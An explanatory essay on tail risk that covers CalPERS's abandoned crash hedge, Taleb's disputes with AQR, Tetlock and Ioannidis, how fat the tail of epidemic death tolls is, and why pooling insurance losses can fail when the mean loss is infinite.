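In 2017 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, hired Universa and another firm, LongTail Alpha, to protect about 5 billion dollars of shares, with plans to cover more. Ben Meng, who became CalPERS's chief investment officer in January 2019, decided to end the programme. Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020) reported that CalPERS gave Universa notice in October 2019 and had no position left by January 2020. Two months later the position would have paid more than 1 billion dollars.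 LongTail's hedge stayed in place until the end of March and made several hundred million dollars.

Meng defended the decision in April at CalPERS's *Investment Committee Open Session* (2020). He cited Ilmanen's article and one by the economist Robert Litterman to argue that options-based hedges do not pay for large investors with long horizons and little debt. He also warned against judging a decision by its outcome. This is fair, because one crash is weak evidence of whether a hedge is worth its cost over decades.

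The disagreement about cost matters more than the missed payout. Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's* reports that Meng put the cost at 3 to 5 percent a year of the amount protected, while Universa put it at 1 to 1.5 percent for its time with CalPERS. If the hedge covered 5 billion dollars, a payout of 1 billion would pay for four to seven years of protection at Meng's figure and 13 to 20 years at Universa's. Ending the hedge therefore made sense on Meng's figures unless such crashes come at least every seven years or so, while on Universa's a crash every 13 years would justify keeping it.

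Meng said that CalPERS's other protection, including government bonds and steadier shares, offset $11 billion of losses in the sell-off. Taleb answered that the same investments had cost the fund about $30 billion by lagging the market in earlier years. His figure was a rough estimate, but he was right that a fair comparison must count missed gains as well as premiums.

Meng also doubted that the options market could protect more than $10 billion of the fund's shares. *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012) describes a similar limit in the 1980s, when institutions wanted more puts than banks would sell. The institutions instead imitated puts by selling shares as prices fell. By October 1987 more than a third of American institutional investors were doing this, and their sales drove prices down further. A hedge that works for a few investors can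 fail, or become much more expensive, if most of them want it.

In May 2020 Taleb accused AQR of publishing flawed reports claiming that tail hedging does not work. AQR's co-founder Cliff Asness joined the dispute, which descended into personal insults, according to FA Magazine's *Black Swan Author Spars With Quant Legend Over Tail Risk Hedges*. Asness argues that continually replacing expired options costs too much in the long run. AQR's paper *Tail Risk Hedging* compares puts with trend following, the strategy of buying assets that have been rising and betting against those that have been falling. Trend following can profit from a long decline without paying premiums, but it may not have time to react to a sudden crash. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) therefore treats the two as complements. AQR and Universa sell competing kinds of protection, so both have a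 commercial interest in the answer.

### What would settle the question

The Chinese news site 金融界 reported in *“黑天鹅之父”塔勒布* (2026) that Taleb warned in October 2026 that tail risk in the market was at an unprecedented high, and that he advised investors to hedge instead of trying to predict. Universa, which he advises, sells such hedges. Spitznagel had called the financial system "the greatest tinderbox-timebomb in financial history" in January 2023, and American shares were setting records when Taleb spoke. Neither warning is evidence that crash protection is too cheap, because neither compares the price of that protection with its likely payout.

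The most direct evidence would be the average payout per dollar of premium on puts with strike prices 20 to 40 percent below the index, including profits from selling them early. Audited returns for every tail-hedging fund, including those that closed, would also help. But if a crash comes every 20 years on average, a century of data contains about five, and chance alone typically changes that number by nearly half. Five crashes are too few to reliably distinguish puts that return 60 cents on the dollar from puts that return 90.

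Comparing the prices of two puts tests for underpricing without waiting for more crashes. If returns have a power-law tail, the expected payout of a remote put is proportional to its distance below the index raised to the power 1 − alpha. A put 30 percent below the index should therefore cost about a quarter as much as one 15 percent below if alpha is 3, and an eighth as much if alpha is 4. The test can't show whether both puts are too cheap, and its result depends on alpha. But any extra charge for crash risk should raise the price of the more remote put most. If that put regularly sold for much less than an eighth of the nearer one's price, Taleb would have strong evidence that the market underestimates the worst crashes.

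## Whether people underestimate rare events, and what probability forecasts leave out

Option prices are an indirect guide to what people believe, because they include a charge for bearing risk. Psychologists and economists have therefore asked people to choose between gambles or to say how likely a crash is. The answers conflict. People tend to give rare events too much weight when someone tells them the odds, and too little when they learn the odds from experience.

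### Described and experienced risks

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles, in 1979. In one experiment, 72 percent of people preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5. When the amounts were losses, 83 percent preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The options in each pair are worth the same on average, so both results suggest that people give a 1-in-1,000 chance too much weight. In their 1992 version of the theory, a typical person treats a 1 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 4 percent.

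Kahneman and Tversky told people the odds of each gamble, information that no investor has about a crash. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev tested how this difference affects choices in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave six choices to 100 students. Half of them read a description of each pair of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click drew a random outcome from that button's gamble. These students could click as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. The table shows how many students chose the option with the higher average value.

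| Higher average value | Alternative | Chosen when described | Chosen after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
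| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third row resembles insurance at slightly less than a fair price. Most students who read the odds paid the 3, while most who sampled risked the loss of 32.

One reason is that the students drew only about 15 outcomes, seven or eight per button. A 10 percent event fails to appear in seven draws about 48 percent of the time, so many students chose without ever seeing the large loss. Much of their error therefore came from the sample rather than faulty reasoning about it. Taleb likewise argues that most samples from a fat-tailed process contain no disaster. Later experiments usually found a smaller gap. Even the rarest outcome the students faced had a 2.5 percent chance, which is far higher than the chance of a market crash on a given day.

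### What investors say about crashes

Since 1989 the economist Robert Shiller has surveyed wealthy individuals and professional investors in the United States. One question asks for the probability that a catastrophic crash, like those of 28 October 1929 or 19 October 1987, will happen within six months. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (2016), by William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Shiller, reports an average answer of 19 percent and a median of 10 percent.

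Two such days between 1929 and 2015 mean that a crash occurred in about 1 percent of half-years. Adding 16 March 2020, when the fall was about as large as in 1929, raises the figure to about 1.5 percent. The median investor therefore put the chance at seven to ten times its historical frequency. Investors gave higher estimates after market falls and gloomy press coverage, and also if they lived near a recent moderate earthquake, which has no bearing on share prices.

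These surveys are the most direct evidence against the claim that investors underestimate crashes. But respondents had nothing to lose by answering wrongly, and some may have been thinking of a slump lasting weeks instead of a single day. Investors who really expected a crash every few years would probably also have held fewer shares than these people did. Still, the gap is so large that it would be odd to take the surveys as a sign of complacency.

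### The chance of an event and the size of the loss

Taleb (2020) objects to such studies in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. He accepts that people overweight small stated probabilities when the payoff is a single fixed sum, but denies that this shows they overestimate real risks, where the payoff has no fixed size.

His argument depends on how much a loss typically exceeds the level that defines the event. Let P(K) be the chance that a loss X exceeds K. A forecaster who treats every such event as costing exactly K expects to lose K·P(K). The true expected loss from these events is

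K·P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term counts K for every loss above the threshold, and the integral adds the amounts by which losses exceed it. If the tail follows a power law, P(x) = C·x^(−alpha), and alpha is above 1, the integral equals K·P(K)/(alpha − 1). Dividing the true expected loss by the forecaster's figure gives

1 + 1/(alpha − 1) = alpha/(alpha − 1).

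The ratio of expected shortfall to value at risk has the same limit, which is 1.5 for an alpha of 3 and 11 for an alpha of 1.1. Under a Gaussian, the ratio falls from 1.37 at the level that one draw in 10 exceeds to 1.06 at the level that one in 10,000 exceeds.

So people can overestimate the chance of a disaster and still underestimate the harm. If alpha is 1.1, someone who estimates the chance at five times its true value but assumes that each event causes a loss of K still underestimates the expected loss by more than half.

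For share prices, though, the correction is too small to support Taleb's claim. An alpha near 3 gives a ratio of 1.5, while investors overstated the chance of a crash by a factor of seven or more. The objection is much stronger for wars and epidemics, where alpha may be close to 1 or below it. Even there, it shows only that people could be underestimating the harm. To show that they do, someone would have to ask them how large they expect the losses to be. Taleb suggests that people asked about floods or botulism may already include severity in their answers, in which case an inflated probability would be a reasonable view of the risk.

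An investor can also forecast correctly and still take a ruinous position. In one of Taleb's examples, a fund predicts that daily price moves, measured in standard deviations, will average less than 1. Each day it earns 1 minus the square of that day's move. It earns 2 in a week with five moves of 1 and two of zero, but loses 18 in a week with one move of 5 and six of zero. The prediction is correct in both weeks, because the average move is 0.71 each time.

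Success can become less likely while contributing more to the expected payoff. Suppose the value of a new company is lognormal with a mean of 1 million dollars. If the standard deviation of its logarithm rises from 1 to 2 and the mean stays the same, the chance that the company is worth more than 1 million drops from 31 to 16 percent. But the contribution of those successes to the mean rises from 690,000 to 840,000 dollars, because they are much larger. An investor who usually picks companies that succeed could easily do worse than one who is usually wrong.

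### Tetlock's case for forecasts that can be scored

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, measures how well people forecast political events. He helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence services. Competitors gave probabilities for events such as the collapse of the Assad government in Syria by a certain date. The organisers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 percent for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better.

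Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credited the win to training, teamwork, better ways of combining forecasts, and elite teams of the best performers, whom they called superforecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reported that the project's average Brier scores over more than 400 questions were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its rivals. The rivals included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

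Tetlock argues that policymakers can't prepare for every threat, so they need to know which warnings to take seriously. A forecaster who warns more readily can catch more real threats but also raises more false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with curves loosely based on the tournament. To catch half of the events that happen, superforecasters raise false alarms for 16 percent of those that don't, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99 percent, superforecasters raise false alarms for 90 percent and ordinary forecasters for 96 percent.

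The numbers also show that better forecasters help least when a government refuses to miss almost any catastrophe, as Taleb advises, because it will respond to nearly every warning anyway. Rarer events also bring more false alarms for each event caught. If the event happens in one case out of 1,000, even the superforecasters who catch half of the events produce about 320 false alarms for each one they catch. The tournament avoided this problem by asking about events that experts had judged 10 to 90 percent likely. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that their methods will probably stop helping at some point as events become rarer, and say nobody knows where that point is.

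Their answer is to split an extreme event into questions about nearer events. Wars between America and China are too rare to show who forecasts them well, but organisers can score forecasts of a small clash in the South China Sea within a year. Such a clash may also be an early warning of something worse. They also ask what an American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent, and if the briefers had a proven record.

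This is a sensible way to learn about clashes, but its value for forecasting a great war depends on how much more likely such a war is after a clash. Estimating that is also a forecast about a rare event, and no tournament can score it quickly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

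### From a joint paper to a quarrel

Taleb and Tetlock once agreed on much of this. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they warned that decision-makers often confuse yes-or-no questions with risks of variable size. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* reprints their example of the First World War. A few observers foresaw a war between Europe's great powers, but almost nobody expected it to kill 20 million people.

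Tetlock and Taleb later disagreed about what their joint paper implied. Tetlock thought it meant that accurate probabilities and precautions against extremes complement each other, while Taleb thought it meant that they do not for fat-tailed quantities. In 2020 Taleb and two co-authors called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues answered that they had never claimed to measure tails. They added that *The Black Swan* had cited Tetlock's earlier tournaments, also graded with Brier scores, as evidence that political experts forecast badly. That is a fair reply, because if Brier scores can be used to identify bad forecasters, they can also be used to identify good ones, at least on yes-or-no questions.

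Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) responded with a new result in *The Probability Conflation*. Under a power law, the loss exceeded with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/alpha). If a forecaster's probability is wrong by a factor of 2, the loss is wrong by a factor of 1.26 when alpha is 3 and by a factor of 3.2 when alpha is 0.6. If the true probability might be arbitrarily close to zero, the average of the possible losses can be infinite, even though the error in the probability is small. But the average is finite, even when alpha is 0.6, if the forecaster's evidence makes probabilities very close to zero unlikely enough.

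The same reply raises the question of what anyone gains from refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent. The gain is usually very small, since the change matters only to someone who would decide differently at 17 percent than at 15. Many more decisions would change if the chance of a pandemic went from 1 to 10 percent.

In Taleb's own formula, the expected loss from events beyond K is K·P(K)·alpha/(alpha − 1), where P(K) is the probability that Tetlock's forecasters estimate. For a known alpha above 1, the expected loss is proportional to P(K), so Taleb goes too far in claiming that skill at estimating this probability provides no information about the loss. He is right that the probability is not enough by itself, because two threats with the same P(K) can have very different expected losses. When alpha is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite for any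 P(K) above zero, and the forecaster also needs to know the largest possible loss.

### The COVID-19 forecasts

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and Taleb debated the COVID-19 pandemic in June 2020. Two forecasting researchers had invited them, hoping to clarify how governments should use forecasts, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020). In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner compared forecasts, including one from the 2009 swine flu epidemic, with outcomes.

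| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care beds needed in New York State | Up to 40,000 | 4,908 in use on 10 April 2020 |
| Deaths in Georgia in the month after reopening | More than 23,000 | 896 |
| American deaths per day on 1 June 2020 | About 3,000 | 731 |
| British deaths from swine flu | 3,100 to 65,000 | 457 |

The three researchers blamed poor data, unrealistic assumptions about how people mix, and models in which a small error grows exponentially. The failures are striking, but the researchers selected the examples, and some of the forecasts may have failed partly because people acted on them. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, point out that a forecast that prompts people to avoid infection can no longer be judged by its accuracy.

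Later studies confirm the general finding. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases up to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of three large waves, forecast ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time.

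Ioannidis and his co-authors were less successful in suggesting that the forecasts had mainly been too gloomy. They wrote when about 450,000 people had died worldwide. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites an estimate of 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, and more than a million deaths in the United States alone. Ioannidis and his co-authors also listed as doubtful a forecast, which proved correct, that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September 2020.

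Taleb and his co-authors thought the modellers would have been wrong to publish single numbers even if those numbers had proved correct. In their example of a skewed distribution, a lognormal, 85 percent of outcomes fall below the mean, and half fall below 13 percent of the mean. Epidemic sizes are skewed because infections multiply. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows about a millionfold in 60 days, but one that doubles every four days grows only 33,000-fold. A modest error in the growth rate therefore produces a 32-fold error in the number of cases.

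Taleb and colleagues show that a growth rate with thin tails can produce outcomes that follow a power law. If total growth r over some period follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance that e^r exceeds x is x^(−1/m), which is a power law with an alpha of 1/m. Real epidemics eventually run out of people to infect, so the power law can't continue forever, but it can describe outcomes over a very wide range.

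Ioannidis and his co-authors replied that no serious modeller summarises such a distribution with a single number. The two sides agreed on this point, and *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, noted that both also distrusted experts certified by the media. Taleb and his co-authors quote a comment in which Gelman agreed with Taleb that point forecasts are nearly useless and added that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard.

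Taleb and Ioannidis disagreed about what to do without a reliable forecast. Taleb argued for acting early, while restricting travel and large gatherings still costs little, and saw lockdowns as the result of failing to do so. He rejected comparing the virus to the risk of driving, because car accidents are not contagious. Ioannidis accepted short lockdowns while little was known. But he objected that prolonged ones could do more harm than they prevented, like fire insurance priced above the value of the house, and cited an estimate of 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. He also asked which extreme Taleb wanted governments to prepare for, since a 1-in-1,000 event calls for different spending from a 1-in-100-trillion event.

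Tetlock made much the same objection. Taleb limits his precautions to fat-tailed threats that multiply and could affect a whole society. This excludes car accidents, but many imaginable threats meet the description. A government that can't afford to prevent all of them has to judge which are more likely.

### How fat the tail of epidemics is

Taleb's case for precaution relied on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), a study of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The Black Death accounted for about 39 percent of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics that killed about 200,000 people or more. They estimated the shape parameter (xi) at 1.62, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.62 and an infinite mean.

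The standard error was 0.52, so the 95 percent range for alpha runs from about 0.4 to 1.7. The data are strong evidence of very fat tails, but they leave open whether alpha is below 1, as Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote. To test the estimate, they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20 percent, 10,000 times, and xi always stayed above 1. This is a mild test, since historians' estimates for the Black Death alone range from 75 to 200 million deaths. It also measures only the effect of errors in the recorded tolls, which is much smaller than the uncertainty from having just 25 large epidemics.

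Ioannidis and colleagues accused the study of "astounding selection bias", because historians mostly recorded the most famous outbreaks. The first epidemic in the data that began in sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS. Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory deliberately studies extremes, and that alpha stayed similar in random selections of 30 epidemics. The first answer works for the many small outbreaks missing from the data, because they don't affect a tail that starts at 200,000 deaths. The second doesn't address the objection, because a random selection from a biased list has the same bias. If historians overlooked epidemics that killed 300,000 people more often than those that killed 30 million, the estimated tail is too fat.

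Corral's *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) showed that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits all 72 epidemics well. A power law fit about as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, and the estimated alpha kept rising with the threshold, as it would if the true distribution were lognormal. Artificial data drawn from the fitted lognormal also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite mean.

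Corral's result undermines the claim of an infinite mean, but it gives little reason to fear epidemics less. With deaths capped at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion, his lognormal has a mean of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, nearly three times the average in the data. Cirillo and Taleb, who also assume that an epidemic can't kill more people than exist, put the mean at 7 million. Both figures are very uncertain, but they are finite, so a government can weigh the expected deaths against the cost of precautions. This weakens Taleb's argument that cost-benefit analysis fails for pandemics because the average does not exist.

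The fitted tail also gives the kind of probability that Tetlock's forecasters produce. Cirillo and Taleb's estimates imply that an epidemic that has killed 200,000 people has about a 15 percent chance of killing more than 15 million. In their data, five of the 25 largest epidemics killed more than 15 million. COVID-19 had killed about 130,000 people when they compiled the data in April 2020. A 15 percent chance of 15 million deaths would have justified expensive precautions, even without a forecast of the final toll.

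## Insurance losses and the limits of pooling

The estimates for epidemics left open whether the tail exponent (alpha) is above or below 1. This matters to insurers because insurance works by averaging losses, and averaging stops reducing the risk of extreme losses once alpha falls to 1.

Suppose each of 10,000 homeowners has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a $200,000 house to fire in a given year. The expected loss is $200 per house. An insurer that charges each homeowner $300 can pay for 15 houses. It expects ten fires, and if they are independent, the chance of more than 15 is about 5 percent. An insurer with a million such houses expects 1,000 fires, with a standard deviation of only 32, and can pay for 1,500, so it will practically never run out of money. The uncertainty per policy shrinks with the square root of the number of policies.

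Insuring more houses in the same town does not protect an insurer against a fire that destroys the town, so insurers spread their policies across regions and treat each hurricane or earthquake as one large loss. But if those losses have very fat tails, pooling them can fail even when they are independent.

### When sharing a loss increases the risk

Suppose two insurers each face an independent loss with a power-law tail, and they agree to split the total equally. Each now pays the average of the two losses. For the average to exceed a very high level x, the sum must exceed 2x, and this almost always happens because one of the losses exceeds 2x by itself. The chance is therefore about

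2 · P(X > 2x) = 2 · 2^(−alpha) · P(X > x) = 2^(1−alpha) · P(X > x).

The table shows the chance that the average of n losses exceeds a very high level, as a multiple of the chance that a single loss does. This multiple is n^(1−alpha).

| Alpha | Average of 2 losses | Average of 100 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 |

*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) credits Fama (1965) with an early result of this kind for stable laws. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved a much stronger one for Pareto distributions, which follow a power law down to a minimum value. If independent losses have the same Pareto distribution and its mean is infinite, any weighted average of them is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum.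 The theorem therefore covers moderate levels as well as the extreme ones to which the formula above is limited.

The proof is short for two equally shared losses with an alpha of 1 and a minimum of 1, where P(X > x) = 1/x. The average reaches x whenever either loss reaches d = 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The chance that at least one loss reaches d is 2/d − 1/d², which is more than 1/x when x is above 1. At x = 10, a single loss has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 10, and the average of two has an 11.5 percent chance.

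An insurer that joins such a pool pays less when its own loss occurs but helps pay for everyone else's. When the mean loss is infinite, the extra payments outweigh the savings, and the insurer's total payment is more likely to exceed any given amount than if it had stayed out of the pool. This can't happen when the mean is finite, because the pool's average loss has the same mean as a single loss, and that mean would have to be higher if the average were more likely to exceed every amount. For profits, the theorem implies the opposite advice, that a company hoping for one enormous success should spread its money over many inventions.

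*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) compares pools and shows that spreading a portfolio's exposure more evenly makes the loss larger. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that sharing can also increase risk when losses tend to be large at the same time.

Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, extends the comparison to losses with different distributions by comparing a pool with bearing all of one loss chosen at random. Vincent also shows that pooling always raises the chance of exceeding small amounts, even when the mean is finite. A homeowner without insurance will probably lose nothing this year, but one who shares the losses of 10,000 houses will almost certainly pay something. Ordinary insurance is worthwhile because it reduces the chance of a large loss in return.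 With infinite-mean Pareto losses, pooling does not reduce the chance of exceeding any amount, however large.

### Which losses have an infinite mean

Losses from large fires mostly seem to have a finite mean. In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, McNeil (1997) studied 2,156 Danish fires from 1980 to 1990 that each cost more than 1 million kroner. He fitted a generalised Pareto distribution above several thresholds, and his shape parameter estimates correspond to an alpha between 1.4 and 2.0, so the mean is probably finite but the variance may be infinite.

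The exact form of the tail is less certain. *Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization* (2026) fits a simple Pareto distribution to the same fires and finds an alpha of 1.26 above 1 million kroner and 1.61 above 10 million. Its tests reject the simple Pareto at the lowest of six thresholds but not at the others. *Alternative modelling and inference methods for claim size distributions* (2019) also finds a simple Pareto tail unlikely for these data and gets a better fit with a thinner tail among the largest fires.

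The table compares fires with other losses for which the number of observations is known. The liability and Norwegian figures come from Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, and the marine and wildfire figures come from *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*. *The Modelling of Operational Risk* describes the bank data, which cover losses from causes such as fraud and system failures.

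| Losses | Data | Alpha | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish fires | 2,156 losses, 1980–90 | 1.3 to 2.0 | Finite |
| Norwegian fires | 4,920 largest claims | 1.2, with a thinner far tail | Finite |
| General liability | 1,500 claims | 1 to 2, with a best fit of 1.5 | Probably finite |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | 1,274 losses, 2003–06 | 0.92 (95% range 0.67 to 1.16) | Disputed |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | 10,915 fires, 1983–95 | 0.85 (95% range 0.78 to 0.92) | Infinite if the power law continues |
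| Operational losses at 89 banks | More than 47,000 losses | 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines | Disputed |

The evidence for an infinite mean is limited. In the bank data, alpha was below 1 in six of the eight business lines, but significantly so in only two. The 95 percent ranges for marine losses and wildfires depend on the assumption that the tail is exactly a power law, which the Danish data give some reason to doubt.

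*Infinite-mean models in risk management* collects estimates of alpha of about 0.7 for some windstorm losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, the same range as for cyber incidents. For earthquakes, a calculation from seismic theory gives 0.6 to 1.5. The low end is close to the alpha for earthquake energy, which is about 0.67 because each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer but releases about 32 times as much energy. Damage need not be proportional to energy, however, because a huge earthquake may strike an empty region, and even one under a city can destroy only what is built there.

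The marine and wildfire data also allow a test that needs no fitted curve. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* rescales the two sets of losses to similar sizes and adds them as if they were independent. Up to the 98.5 percent level, the value at risk of the sum was larger than the two separate values at risk combined, so pooling the losses increased the measured risk. This is evidence that diversification can fail at levels an insurer cares about, but it doesn't prove that the mean is infinite, because finite-mean losses can show the same pattern at moderate levels.

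Estimates of the capital a bank needs become enormous when alpha is low. Moving from the 99 percent level to the 99.9 percent level multiplies value at risk by 10^(1/alpha), which is about 2 if alpha is 3 but 18 if alpha is 0.8. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, called this the "one loss causes ruin" problem. (The LDA, or loss distribution approach, calculates a bank's capital from fitted loss distributions.) If the losses in one business line have an infinite mean, the expected loss of the whole bank is infinite, however safe its other businesses are.

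### Every real loss has a limit

An insurer never has to pay an infinite amount. A fire can't cost more than the property it destroys, most policies have a limit, and there is only so much money in the world. So the mean of an insured loss is always finite, and the theorem of Chen and his co-authors never applies exactly.

Albrecher and Beirlant present annual German flood losses for 1980–2013 that follow a power law until the 15 worst years, then level off. They estimate an upper limit on annual losses of 0.28 percent of the value of the country's buildings. This estimate needs caution, since the losses may level off only because the worst flood has not happened yet. The data end before the July 2021 floods, the costliest natural disaster in German history.

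Defenders of infinite-mean models accept that losses are bounded, but reply that the mean then depends on the bound chosen. For losses with a minimum of 1 million dollars and an alpha of 0.7, the mean is about 24 million if losses can't exceed 1 billion, and about 50 million if they can reach 10 billion. With an alpha of 2, the mean is about 2 million in both cases. An insurer whose claims fit an infinite-mean model can therefore calculate a finite premium, but the premium depends heavily on a limit that may be hard to estimate from past claims.

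A high limit on losses also does not protect a small pool. Suppose an insurer sets aside $100 million for each policy, and losses have an alpha of 0.7 and a limit of $1 billion. With one policy, the insurer has a 4 percent chance of running out of money. With ten, it has $1 billion, which a single loss at the limit would exhaust, and the chance rises to at least 7.7 percent. With 100 policies, the chance drops below 1 in 10,000, because several losses near the limit would have to happen together.

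In 2009 the economists Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden described a "nondiversification trap", in which a large enough pool would make every member safer but a small one makes its members worse off, so no insurer wants to join first. The trap could explain why private markets offer so little cover for some catastrophes even when the world's insurers have enough money between them to provide it. It matters less for house fires, which are numerous, than for major earthquakes, because only a limited number of earthquake zones are far enough apart to count as independent.

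*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* models insurers that already hold infinite-mean losses. These insurers never agree to divide the losses up, although they would share finite-mean losses in proportion. But they can all gain by passing some of the risk to outside investors who hold none of it and tolerate risk better. Catastrophe bonds work in roughly this way. Investors earn a high interest rate but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, investors lost the full 150 million dollars of a bond that protected the Jamaican government.

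### Pricing a loss that has hardly ever happened

Insurers usually pass the risk of very large claims to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. In a quota-share contract, the reinsurer pays a fixed share of every claim, which reduces the insurer's losses but leaves alpha unchanged. In an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays the part of a claim that falls between a lower and an upper limit, a range called a layer. For catastrophes, the total of all claims from one event often counts as a single claim.

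A reinsurer finds the expected payout on a layer by using the fitted tail to add up the chance of exceeding each level between the layer's two limits. McNeil did this with the Danish fire losses for a layer from 50 to 200 million kroner, where he had only six observations. The table shows how his results changed with the data he used. The two middle columns give the loss, in millions of kroner, that one fire in 1,000 or 10,000 should exceed, and the last column gives the expected payout per fire. All figures are for fires with losses above 1 million kroner.

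| Fires used for the fit | Alpha | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Payout on the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 above 10 million | 2.0 | 95 | 306 | 0.13 |
| The same, without the largest | 2.6 | 77 | 201 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus an invented fire of 350 million | 1.7 | 118 | 469 | 0.19 |
| 362 above 4 million | 1.4 | 147 | 770 | 0.24 |

With nearly 200 such fires a year, the expected annual payout on the layer ranges from about 18 million to 47 million kroner. Removing only the largest fire, a loss of 263 million kroner, cuts the price by almost a third. This supports the objection that a few records drive the estimates, but the same objection applies to anyone who uses those records to argue that the tail is thin. McNeil thought a cautious insurer might prefer the lower threshold, which gives the higher price. He also noted that competition can push insurers towards the higher threshold,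 which lets them charge less.

Reinsurers often have even worse data. They may not see claims below their layer or the full size of claims above it. Liability claims can take decades to settle. Albrecher and Beirlant also mention risks that reinsurers have to price without any observations.

For natural disasters, the industry therefore relies on catastrophe models, which simulate many thousands of years of storms or earthquakes, estimate the damage to each insured building, and apply the terms of each policy. They gained influence after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which cost insurers about 15 billion dollars and bankrupted several of them. Such a model can include a storm worse than any on record, and it uses knowledge about wind and buildings that past claims do not contain. But it can estimate only the kinds of damage its designers thought of. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the models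 made little allowance for the failure of the levees that protected New Orleans, just as the casino owner's models of gambling losses left out kidnapping.

When insurers can't set a price they trust, they exclude the risk. Standard home insurance in the United States does not cover floods, earthquakes, wars or nuclear accidents. Governments insure some of the excluded risks. The American government has sold flood insurance since 1968. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay a large share of insurers' losses from future attacks, up to 100 billion dollars a year. This limit applies the same idea as Taleb's advice to cap losses in the fourth quadrant. It protects insurers and the treasury, but others must bear any losses above it.

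### The Los Angeles fires of 2025

In January 2025, wildfires around Los Angeles cost insurers about 40 billion dollars. That was roughly three times as much as the 2018 Camp Fire, previously the most expensive wildfire for insurers anywhere.

Under a power law, the chance that a new record loss is at least r times the old record is r^(−alpha). The chance that it is at least three times the old record is 33 percent if alpha is 1, 11 percent if alpha is 2 and 4 percent if alpha is 3. The Los Angeles fires are about what one would expect if insured wildfire losses have a tail as fat as that of Alberta's firefighting costs. But one record is weak evidence, and part of the increase reflects where people had built expensive houses, which a fixed distribution does not account for.

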